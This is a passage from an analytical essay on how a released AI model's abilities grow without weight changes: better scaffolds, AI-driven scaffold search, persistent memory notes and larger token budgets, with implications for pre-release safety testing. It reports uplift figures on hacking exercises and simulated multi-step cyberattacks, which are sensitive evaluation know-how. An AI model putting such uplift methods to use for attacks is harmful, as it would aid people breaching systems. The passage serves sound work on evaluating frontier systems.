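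The same assumptions imply that progress slows down. The nth attempt has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the first thousand attempts produce about 7.5 records on average, and the next nine thousand add only about 2.3. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, similarly hypothesizes that a few basic tools bring large early gains, followed by a plateau, but it does not measure this. If the pattern holds, people will need new kinds of ideas to keep a frozen model improving at a good pace.

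New tools, data and models could help people get more out of a frozen model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes how strong models can write scaffolds that improve weaker ones without changing their weights, so a model released in June could find better ways to use one released in January. Under the rule given earlier, a scaffold that someone could have written in January only draws out an ability the January model already had, whereas information about a software flaw that first appeared in March adds something new.

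This distinction is little help to a developer who has to make a release decision in January with the scaffolds that exist then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that tests its models with "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" in mind. The company says it also considers how automated AI research might lead to further enhancements, but the reviewers wanted more detail on how it does so. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model whose score has stopped rising might still improve with a larger inference budget or a different scaffold.

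A developer can still allow for later gains without predicting each one, as long as it has some idea of their total size. Goemans and colleagues think estimating that size is most promising for inference gain, because performance tends to follow regular trends as computation increases. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, and even the current gain from restricted assets is difficult to determine. I therefore take their claim about foresight to mean only that developers cannot foresee the particular uses. They may still be able to forecast part of the improvement.

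The evidence on copying a scaffold from one model to another is mixed. Poetiq published its scaffold, and the company reports similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 that improved every other model tried on three sets of business tasks, with no further adjustment. But *Reinforcement Building* (2026) found that a scaffold built for one model lowered another's success rate on software security tasks by 12 percentage points. The same scaffold raised a weaker model's rate by 24 points, because it contained general repair procedures that the weaker model lacked, but that model gained 32 points from a scaffold of its own.

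For a decision about a single release, however, a scaffold matters if it can spread among users of that model, even if it works on no other. It should work as well for the second user as for the first. The main obstacles to its spread are the cost of running it and, for asset gain, access to the asset. If a scaffold is published, the developer can also see and test it. A group planning an attack has a strong reason to keep its scaffold secret, so the developer is least likely to learn about the most dangerous scaffolds.

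## The case that a deployed system can learn on the job

Poetiq's engineers improved Gemini 3 Pro by building better software around it. Some researchers also expect a deployed system to improve from its own work, without engineers rebuilding it or any change to its weights. The system would keep a record of its work, either in a very long context window or as notes in external memory, and use that record to do the next job better.

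### Fitting a job into the context window

Dario Amodei has argued that a model can learn through a long context window. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term." He would need days or weeks to read a million words, so he estimated that a million tokens can hold days of human learning. He thought that this, combined with the broad knowledge from training, might be enough for his "country of geniuses in a data center." He wasn't certain, but he expected the combination to get a large part of the way there.

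Patel asked Amodei when a model could match a video editor who had worked on the show for six months. Amodei said the model would not need the six months. Before starting work, it would look through the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, study the history of edits and question the staff. He guessed that this was one to three years away. He made a similar point about programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code but a model can read it. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is itself a written record of the work. Amodei took this as support for his view, because reading the code gave the model everything a person would have had to learn.

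Both may be right. Reading can replace experience when someone has written the experience down, but it is unclear how much of other jobs people have recorded or could record.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much recorded work would fit. A system that saves two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, fills a window of a million tokens in 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour. Text takes far less room. Suppose a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens, and the whole day to roughly 100,000. These rates give very different answers:

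| Context window | Work that fits as screenshots | Work that fits as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Half an hour | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 6 hours | 100 days |
| 40 million tokens | 22 hours | 400 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 8 months | About 270 years |

(The eight months assume recording day and night. With eight-hour working days, ten billion tokens of screenshots would cover nearly three years.)

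At the text rate, the coding assistant's six months with its team would come to about 18 million tokens, far more than current products accept. By Patel's figures for Llama 3 70B, keeping them in context would take 5.8 terabytes of memory, about 40 times as much as the model's weights, though newer designs need less. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind chose not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run.

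Amodei regards this as an engineering problem. He told the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that nothing prevents a context window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime, and that it would fill many, though not all, of the gaps in what models can learn. Epoch AI estimated that context windows were growing thirtyfold a year. Products have not kept up that pace. Claude Code's million-token window in 2026 is about eight times the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4 Turbo offered in 2023.

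A large window also helps little if the model becomes erratic before filling it. Epoch AI reports that on Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, some models began to behave erratically and lost large sums long before their windows were full. Amodei suggests that such problems arise because a company may train a model on shorter texts than it later lets users enter. If so, the solution is more training on long texts, which a released model can't receive and still remain frozen. The long-context argument therefore applies mostly to future models. A released model can use the window it already has, and its developer can enlarge that window with some loss of quality.

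Amodei also puts less weight on learning than Patel does. He imagines ten million Nobel laureates who cannot read a new textbook or absorb anything else, and expects they would still make many breakthroughs in biology.

### Notes that outlast the model

The proposal called prosaic continual learning, which came up earlier in the dispute about chess, does not need an enormous window. After each job, the model writes a few short notes for every later session to load, and longer documentation that later sessions can open when they need it. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and half of it is reserved for the task at hand. If the system does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of short notes, the notes fill the other half in

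500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

or in 500 days if it adds only 1,000 tokens a day. By then the developer may well have released a better model, which takes over the notes, shortens them and carries on. Knowledge of the workplace builds up in the notes, and general ability rises from one model to the next. Supporters think this covers most of what employers want from learning on the job.

Proponents concede that notes make a model better informed but not more intelligent, and that memory features have often worked badly. They attribute the bad results to models being poor at writing notes. To write a good note, a model has to work out what it learned on the job and what a fresh copy would already know.

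This is a weaker claim about frozen models than it seems, because much of the improvement comes from regular releases of new models. But it does complicate testing those new models. The programmer's team will use the assistant's successor with six months of the old assistant's notes, so a developer that tests the successor with an empty memory has not tested the system the team will use.

Nathan Lambert drew a similar conclusion in his Interconnects reply to Patel. He argued that language models will never learn continually in the way humans do, but that this hardly matters, just as airliners don't need to work like birds. He expected systems built from several models to search through all of a user's recent work and adapt so well that nobody could tell the difference. He thought this would take only "more context and more horsepower", and predicted that products would manage context better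 in 2026 and seem to adapt rapidly by 2027. He cited ChatGPT's memory, which had become much more useful to him, and newer models' better use of long contexts. Both are encouraging, but neither shows a system getting better at a job over months. Part of his forecast also doesn't apply to a frozen model, because "more horsepower" includes better models.

### How context can act like a change in the weights

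Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that text in the context window has exactly the same effect on a model's output as a certain change to its weights would. This weakens the contrast Byrnes and Patel draw between reading notes and real learning, which changes the learner's own connections.

Language models are usually transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Inside a block, a step called attention first mixes information from the context into the list of numbers, or vector, that represents the current token. The block then multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W, and processes the result further. Let a be the vector that attention produces from the question alone, and b the vector it produces when the context is there too. The block computes Wa without the context and Wb with it. Dherin and colleagues show that the block could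 do without the context, and still give the same output, if its weights were W + ΔW, where

ΔW = W(b − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(b − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels. So (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(b − a) = Wb.

A small example confirms it. Let W have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), let a = (1, 2), and suppose the context turns this into b = (3, 1). Then:

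- Without the context, the block computes Wa = (1, 3).
- With the context, it computes Wb = (3, 4).
- The difference b − a is (2, −1), W(b − a) is (2, 1), and ‖a‖² is 1 + 4 = 5.
- ΔW therefore has the rows (0.4, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.4), and W + ΔW has the rows (1.4, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.4).
- The changed weights give (W + ΔW)a = (1.4 + 1.6, 1.2 + 2.8) = (3, 4), the same as with the context.

Both rows of ΔW are multiples of (1, 2), which makes ΔW a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of change a matrix can undergo.

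The formula alone is little evidence of learning. For any single nonzero vector, some rank-one change to the weights will produce any desired output, and Dherin and colleagues point out that their result holds even for an untrained model with random weights. Their experiments are better evidence. They gave a small transformer examples of a linear function in its context window, and separately trained some of its weights on the same examples. The error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the weight changes implied by the formula pointed in nearly the same direction as those made by training. In a simplified model with suitably chosen weights, reading the examples was equivalent to exactly one step of gradient descent, the standard training method.

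One step is far fewer than the millions Byrnes has in mind, and he already grants that context can imitate a few. The experiments also used small models whose only task was fitting linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the mathematics but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to later work.

The mathematics itself has limits. The computer never calculates ΔW, and the weights stay as they were. ΔW also depends on the question. Suppose a second question gives the vector (2, −1), which the same context turns into (3, 0). With the context, the block computes (3, 3). With the weights changed as for the first question, it computes (2, 1), the same as with no context. No single change to the weights exactly reproduces the context's effect on every question. Dherin and colleagues found one that came close for a model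 with a single block, by fitting it to as many as 100 questions at once. Installing such a change permanently would be further training.

The effect ends when the context is gone, because b then equals a and ΔW is zero. Transformer compares a model with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A note affects the model again each time a session loads it. A system with fixed weights can therefore build on its experience only through what it stores and later reads.

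### A memory loop, step by step

The earlier notation needs one addition. A system with many notes can't load them all, so let R(m, x) be the notes that the scaffold retrieves from the memory m for the question x. The system then draws its answer from

p(· | w, R(m, x), x)

where w, the weights, never changes. All the learning happens in m, through a loop:

1. The system attempts a task.
2. It gets feedback, such as a test result or a correction from the user.
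3. It writes a lesson, which explains what went wrong or what worked.
4. The scaffold stores the lesson outside the model.
5. When a later task begins, the scaffold retrieves the lessons that seem relevant and puts them into the context window.
6. If new feedback contradicts a lesson, the system revises or deletes it.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes one way to divide this work. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a growing playbook. The entries are meant to preserve detail that would be lost if a model repeatedly condensed everything into a brief summary.

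The notes can be stored outside the developer's systems. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the customer decides where and how to store them, so Anthropic may never see what a system built on its model has learned.

To see the loop at work, suppose the programmer's company builds its own payment service in March, two months after the assistant's release. The assistant works with the service in three sessions:

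| Session | Note loaded at the start | Attempt and feedback | Note stored at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, refunds | None | The assistant enters a refund of $12.50 as 12.50. A test fails because the service expects 1250. | "The payment service takes amounts in cents. Multiply by 100." |
| April, subscriptions | The note from March | The assistant enters $30 as 3000, and the tests pass the first time. | The same note |
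| May, sales in Japan | The note from March | The assistant enters ¥5,000 as 500000. A test fails because the yen has no cents in use. | "The payment service takes amounts in the smallest unit in use: cents for dollars, whole yen for yen." |

In April, a lesson from one task helps with another. The improvement is new by the rule given earlier, because the service didn't exist in January and nobody could have written the note then. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, suggests confirming that the memory caused the improvement by running an identical copy of the system and wiping its memory between tasks. In April, the copy would probably repeat March's mistake.

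In May, the same note causes a mistake that the assistant might have avoided without it. The note was too broad from the start, but every test in March used dollars, so no feedback could have revealed this. The assistant recovers only because it replaces the note. If it could only add notes, both versions would remain and a later session might follow the wrong one. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites an experiment in which the facts changed after an agent had learned them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

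Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that a system also has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what it will face next. To address this, Anthropic has Claude organize its notes and correct mistakes in them afterward, a process it calls dreaming. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on this work, describes an example from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap. While dreaming, it compared the note with the log of what had happened and corrected the error, and it later got through. Such a review can fix a note that contradicts the log, but it could not have fixed the note about cents in April, because nothing in the log contradicted that note yet.

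### What the loop depends on

The loop needs reliable feedback. The payment tests gave a clear, correct result at once. A video editor may wait weeks to learn how many people watched an episode, and the number depends on the guest as well as the editing. A system that draws the wrong conclusion from such a number will store that conclusion and follow it in every later session. Learning on the job should therefore help most where scaffolds like Poetiq's do, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and finding software flaws.

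The system also has to find the right lesson when it needs it. Lorica describes a framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked six memory entries before seeing the task. It retrieved the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available (26%), so it could get only about a quarter of the possible benefit, however good its rules were. Engineers can fix this kind of fault, and the system might then improve suddenly because the lessons would already be stored.

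A retrieved lesson helps only if the model uses it well. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), by Engram, a company that works on memory for AI, reports experiments in which models were given a fixed set of good notes and then trained further in how to use them. The training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, so skill at using notes depends partly on the weights. A frozen model is limited to the skill it had at release, but its successor may get more out of the same notes.

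Finally, lessons have to carry over to new tasks. A note that records how to repair one line of code is useful only if the same line breaks again. The note about cents was more general, so it helped with subscriptions as well as refunds, but that generality also led to the error with yen. Supporters of prosaic continual learning would train models to find the right level of generality by scoring each model on how well fresh copies given its notes perform on both similar and unfamiliar tasks. This training would also have to happen before release.

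Even a loop that works perfectly can fix only failures caused by missing knowledge. Suppose the assistant fails at 100 tasks a month, 60 because it doesn't know something about the project and 40 because it can't follow a difficult chain of reasoning. Good notes could in time prevent nearly all of the 60. If no note can supply the missing reasoning, the other 40 will continue until somebody improves the scaffold, pays for more computation or replaces the model.

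## How much scaffolds and computing power add to a frozen model

When the coding assistant fails for reasons that no note can fix, a better scaffold or more computation per task may still help without changing its weights. Measured gains from better scaffolds range from nothing to more than 40 percentage points, depending largely on how good the original scaffold was. Gains from computation rise more smoothly as the amount increases, but they level off early on some kinds of task and continue on others.

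### Scaffolds that people built

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, studied how much it could improve a model's performance after the developer had finished training it. It built agents on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or answering a question with the help of the web. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 completed about 5% of the tasks straight after pre-training and 30% after OpenAI's post-training. That gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. METR then added better tools, rewrote the instructions, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the most promising one. These changes raised the score to 38%.

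Only the last eight points are relevant to a frozen model, because post-training changes the weights. Each score had a margin of error of about six points, so even that eight-point gain may be due to chance. METR had also trained a copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among the eight actions, so part of the gain may have depended on further training. METR saw the result as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such work. But it had tried only some of the known techniques and expected that there was still substantial room for improvement.

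Two years later, METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) addressed a common objection to its measurements, that commercial coding products should do better than METR's own simple scaffolds. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code against Opus 4.5 in a simple loop where the model acts and then sees the result. It also tested GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, against GPT-5 in a scaffold that rates several possible actions before each step. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat the other scaffold in 14.5%, so neither product had a clear advantage.

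Both products are designed for a user who checks in on the work, which may have lowered their performance. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help to a user who did not exist. The result shows that extensive commercial work on a scaffold doesn't necessarily make an agent better at tasks it does alone.

On other tasks, the choice of scaffold matters a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was the plain loop, another wrote a complete plan before acting, and the third divided planning, acting and checking among three roles. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. That gap excludes attempts ruined by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points.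 GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode, so a separate planning step probably added more than it would in normal use.

Public leaderboards show gaps of a similar size. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 58% in Claude Code, 75% in a well-engineered public scaffold called Terminus-KIRA, and 82% in ForgeCode, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the last score from ForgeCode's public code. A tester who used only Claude Code would have measured a score at least 17 points lower than anyone could have gotten with published software.

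Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a model succeeds at without changing its total score much. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) compared the model makers' own scaffolds with a minimal one on 16 engineering design tasks. With the minimal scaffold, GPT-6.1 Sol did better on four tasks and worse on eleven, while Sonnet 5.5 did better on eight and worse on five. Total scores differed much less between scaffolds than scores on single tasks did.

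*ReCreate* (2026) treats such differences as unused ability. In its example, one model solved 147 software problems with the best of several scaffolds and 184 with at least one of them, so a better scaffold might recover the other 37. Some of those 37 were probably solved by luck, since repeated runs of the best scaffold would also have solved more than 147 in total. A fair comparison would give the best scaffold as many attempts as all the others had together.

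### Letting AI search for the scaffold

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly left the design work to AI. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays frozen. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
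2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks, and keeps it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. The useful changes included viewing files a few lines at a time and having a model choose the best of several attempts.

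Engineers already knew most of these tricks. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), human-built scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34% and 54% on the same kind of problem. The search therefore reached roughly the level of good human work, and its 30-point gain mostly reflects how bare the first version was. A control experiment gives better evidence that improved scaffolds helped the system find further improvements, at least for 80 rounds. When the original agent, rather than the improved versions, made all the changes, progress soon slowed. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

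Lee and colleagues started from stronger scaffolds. Their search program is Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Before it writes a new scaffold, it can read the code, scores and full logs of all the earlier ones, and it chooses which files to open. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. On TerminalBench-2, the search raised Opus 4.6's score to 76.4%, from 74.7% with the Terminus-KIRA scaffold. That is a gain of one or two tasks out of 89, and they searched and tested on the same tasks. The weaker Haiku 4.5 gained about four points. They found a clearer improvement in sorting texts into categories, where they kept the test questions separate from the search. An open model reached 48.6% on this task, against 40.9% with the best earlier design.

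Unlike a score, a log often shows where a scaffold failed. In the text experiment, the median candidate scored 50% on the search questions when the search program could read full logs, and about 35% when it saw only scores or summaries.

The most striking gains appear in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where strong models wrote scaffolds to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what the characters in a story know, believe and want. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini answered 49% correctly. The strong models could practice on 5% of the questions, and with their scaffolds GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76% over 57 runs. Every run beat the original 49%, and the best reached 91%.

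But much of the work no longer came from GPT-5.4-mini. The builders wrote ordinary code to exploit regularities in the questions. On one of the four question sets, code answered about 94% of the questions without consulting the model. One scaffold by Opus 4.7 used code for practically every question in all four sets and still scored 88%. Opus 4.7 had solved the puzzle in advance and written the solution as a program, so the weaker model's abilities hardly mattered. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, it gained between 17 and 22 points, which is a better guide to what its weights could contribute. The larger figure is still relevant to a release decision, because a user can obtain the program too.

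In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether elaborate scaffolds are generally better than simple ones at searching for solutions to mathematical problems, such as how to pack circles into a space. They argue that most comparisons use too few runs to distinguish a good design from a lucky one, so they collected more than 3.1 million model outputs from 30 scaffolds, using four open models on three problems. Their baseline repeatedly modified the best solution so far. For each combination of model and problem, every scaffold could use the same number of outputs.

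No scaffold was reliably best across the twelve pairings, and the most elaborate ones generally did worse than simpler designs. Holding the number of outputs fixed matters here because many scaffolds work partly by running the model more often, and researchers can otherwise mistake the effect of extra computation for that of a clever design. Gupta and colleagues did get better results by starting several scaffolds, dropping the weak ones early and giving their share of the budget to the rest. Someone with a particular problem can therefore gain from trying several scaffolds, even if none is best in general.

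Searching for scaffolds has also become cheap. In 2025, one run by Zhang and colleagues took about two weeks and considerable spending. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes a $4.03 search that produced a scaffold with which DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 73 of 89 command-line tasks. This tied the score of Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model.

### Whether the gain survives on another model

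If a scaffold worked only with the model it was made for, people would have to start again after each release. Most of the tests show that at least part of the gain carries over. They include *AutoSaddler* (2026), which moved scaffolds from a strong model to a weaker one:

| Source | Developed with | Moved to | Tasks | Score with the old scaffold | Score with the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
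| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | ITBench | 50.8% | 78.7% |
| *StarHarness* | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 37.8% | 48.5% |
| *AutoSaddler* | Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GAIA2 | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| *SelfSearch* | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | SWE-bench | 81.7% | 83.3% to 85.0% |

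The size of the gain varies widely. It was largest where the old scaffold did badly and smallest where it already solved most of the tasks. The gain also depends on the method. In the *AutoSaddler* comparison, a scaffold from Lee and colleagues' method scored 30.2% with Haiku 4.5, practically the same as the default. Lee and colleagues got better results in mathematics, where a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems helped all five models they tried, by 4.7 points on average. A standard keyword search alone provided 3.4 of those points.

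In *StarHarness*, improving the older model's scaffold raised scores more than switching to the newer model did. GPT-5.4 with the new scaffold beat GPT-5.5 with the old one on all three sets of business tasks, by 24 points on two of them and 6 on the third. When both models used the new scaffold, GPT-5.5 led by only 2 to 5 points. These scores are for the full sets, which include tasks used in the search for the new scaffold, and might be lower on tasks the search didn't use.

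Some researchers expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve, but the evidence conflicts. The survey found that scores varied across scaffolds by 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only about 4 for Opus 4 and 4.5, although it covered fewer scaffolds for the newer models. The results in *AI4AI at Test-Time* also support this expectation. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which already answered 76% of the questions about stories, gained 11 points on average, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini with the same builders. Its score on a question set fell in 9 of 20 cases, mostly where it had already been doing well. Starace had also predicted smaller gaps for stronger models, but found that Opus 4.7 gained the most of the three Claude models on the harder questions after excluding the faulty runs.

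These findings fit together if scaffolds help mainly with errors that a model could avoid. A stronger model makes fewer such errors on easy tasks, but people then give it harder ones. The effect of a scaffold still depends on the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard of 18 models and found that switching from one scaffold to another improved some models' results on the GAIA questions and worsened others'. A different switch improved every model's results on a set of scientific programming tasks.

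Scaffolds carry over to new kinds of task less well. Zhang and colleagues' system developed one scaffold on a different set of programming problems, and that scaffold raised SWE-bench scores from 20% to 24.5%. When the system searched on SWE-bench directly, it reached 50%. *MemoHarness* (2026) likewise reports improvements on some unfamiliar tests but not others. Tools may carry over better than wording. *Harness Engineering* cites an experiment in which new tools added 3.3 points and long-term memory added 5.6, while the new standing instructions alone lowered the score by 2.3. The complete scaffold then worked on four families of models.

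### What a larger token budget buys

A user without a better scaffold can still let the model work longer. The most thorough test of this is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, but not every combination. The main experiment ran six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. The data for the other two benchmarks, which concern cyberattacks, come from earlier tests of ten models on one and five on the other.

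They kept the scaffold simple and changed three things:

- They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt in the main experiment, and up to 100 million in the cyber tests. Published tests of the same kind often allow far fewer.
- When the text in the context window passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and carried on. An attempt could thus run much longer than the window.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers. A separate model ended the attempt if three in a row amounted to the same answer.

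In half of the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

The researchers calculated the share of attempts that had succeeded within each token budget, which gives a capability curve. The table compares scores at the largest budget that others typically use with scores at the study's largest budget. Because the budgets rose by very different factors, the last column divides each gain by log₁₀(new budget / old budget) to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase.

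| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Study's limit | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
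| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The budget on TerminalBench grew by only 37%, which helps explain why the results look flat. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath result is less certain because the study used only twelve problems, so each one is worth about eight percentage points.

In cybersecurity, all ten models' scores were also still rising at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 hacking exercises. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, adds that models solved about 8% of its hacking exercises only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. The other cyber benchmark, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

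HealthBench is the clearest case of scores levelling off as models use more tokens. All six models stopped improving before they had used 16,000 tokens, and giving them several hundred times as many made almost no difference. AISI thinks that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, which was also true of Poetiq's scaffold. A model giving medical advice has nothing it can run to check its answer. The study does not rule out other explanations, such as a poorly suited scaffold or grader.

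METR found a similar limit in software. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, which is consistent with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro. METR's agents from 2024 had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so the point where extra tokens stop helping depends on the model as well as the task. On most benchmarks in the AISI study, newer models made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens.

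### The role of feedback

A large budget helps partly because it lets the model answer again. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the remaining three benchmarks, perhaps because on two of them the model could learn much the same thing by running code.

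A hacker can tell from the target whether an attempt worked, but a scientist with an unsolved question has nobody to say which of several answers is correct. The hacking exercises always included this feedback, so their curves apply to situations where it is available.

The scoring is generous even without feedback, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, while real users have to pick one. When only the first or last answer counted, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models tended to find a good answer and then make it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The curves therefore show what users could get if they had a reliable way to recognize a good answer, which some users will not have.

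The same caution applies to splitting a budget among several independent attempts. With ten short attempts instead of one long one, the chance of at least one success rose by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 points on the three benchmarks where the model uses tools. Those tasks need long chains of steps, and a tenth of the budget may run out before the model finishes. On TerminalBench, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with the budget split.

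In other respects the study probably understates what computation can do, because it used one plain scaffold throughout and did not try methods that explore many branches or check each step. Scaffolds and computation can also overlap, since a good scaffold is often a way of using tokens well. Adding the gains from separate studies of each would therefore count some of the improvement twice.

### Thirteen months of progress from a larger budget

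A change in points is hard to interpret, so AISI also estimates time horizons for its hacking exercises. These horizons use a success rate of 80%. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The number of doublings is

log₂(14 / 2) ≈ 2.8

At a budget of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had earlier found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months. The larger budget is therefore worth about

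2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

of progress. Put another way, a tester who always allows 2.5 million tokens would have to wait about 13 months for a new model to reach the 14 hours that existing ones can reach now.

Those figures describe a trend across models. As an example of the effect on a single frozen model, AISI cites a recent one whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in tokens. That sixfold rise is 2.6 doublings, or about 12 months of progress.

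Both conversions depend on the rate chosen. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, progress is about 60% faster when it measures horizons at 50 million tokens. If the doubling time shrinks in proportion, to about 2.9 months, the same 2.8 doublings take 8 months. The horizons are also rough estimates. If the smaller horizon were 2.5 hours instead of 2, the result at the original rate would be just under 12 months.

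The conversion also applies only when the later model gets the small budget. An earlier model with 20 times that budget matches it, but the later model would improve with a larger budget too. The result comes from short, self-contained hacking exercises with feedback, and HealthBench would not produce a similar one, because scores there stay flat as the budget grows. The conversion may not hold at larger budgets, since every curve must level off once the model has solved every task it can.

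Tokens do not seem to be the only constraint, even in this range. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens needed for a task grows in proportion to the time it takes a human, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. If the token budget were the only limit, 20 times as many tokens should have extended the horizon at least twentyfold. It grew sevenfold, so the models must have failed many of the longer exercises for some other reason.

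### When the same money buys more tokens

Users usually have a budget in dollars, so the price of tokens determines how far along the curve they get. At p dollars per million tokens, D dollars buys D / p million tokens. When the price halves, the same budget buys twice as many tokens, so the model does more even though nobody has found a better way to use it.

Suppose a frozen model has a horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million, and that the horizon follows a power law in between. With n for the number of tokens in millions, the horizon in hours is then

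H(n) = 2 × (n / 2.5)^0.65

because 20^0.65 is about 7. If a user always spends $5 per task and the price starts at an invented $2 per million tokens, the horizon grows as follows:

| Price per million tokens | Tokens for $5 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 2.5 million | 2.0 hours |
| $1.00 | 5 million | 3.1 hours |
| $0.50 | 10 million | 4.9 hours |
| $0.25 | 20 million | 7.7 hours |

A developer could have seen the 7.7 hours from the start by testing with 20 million tokens.

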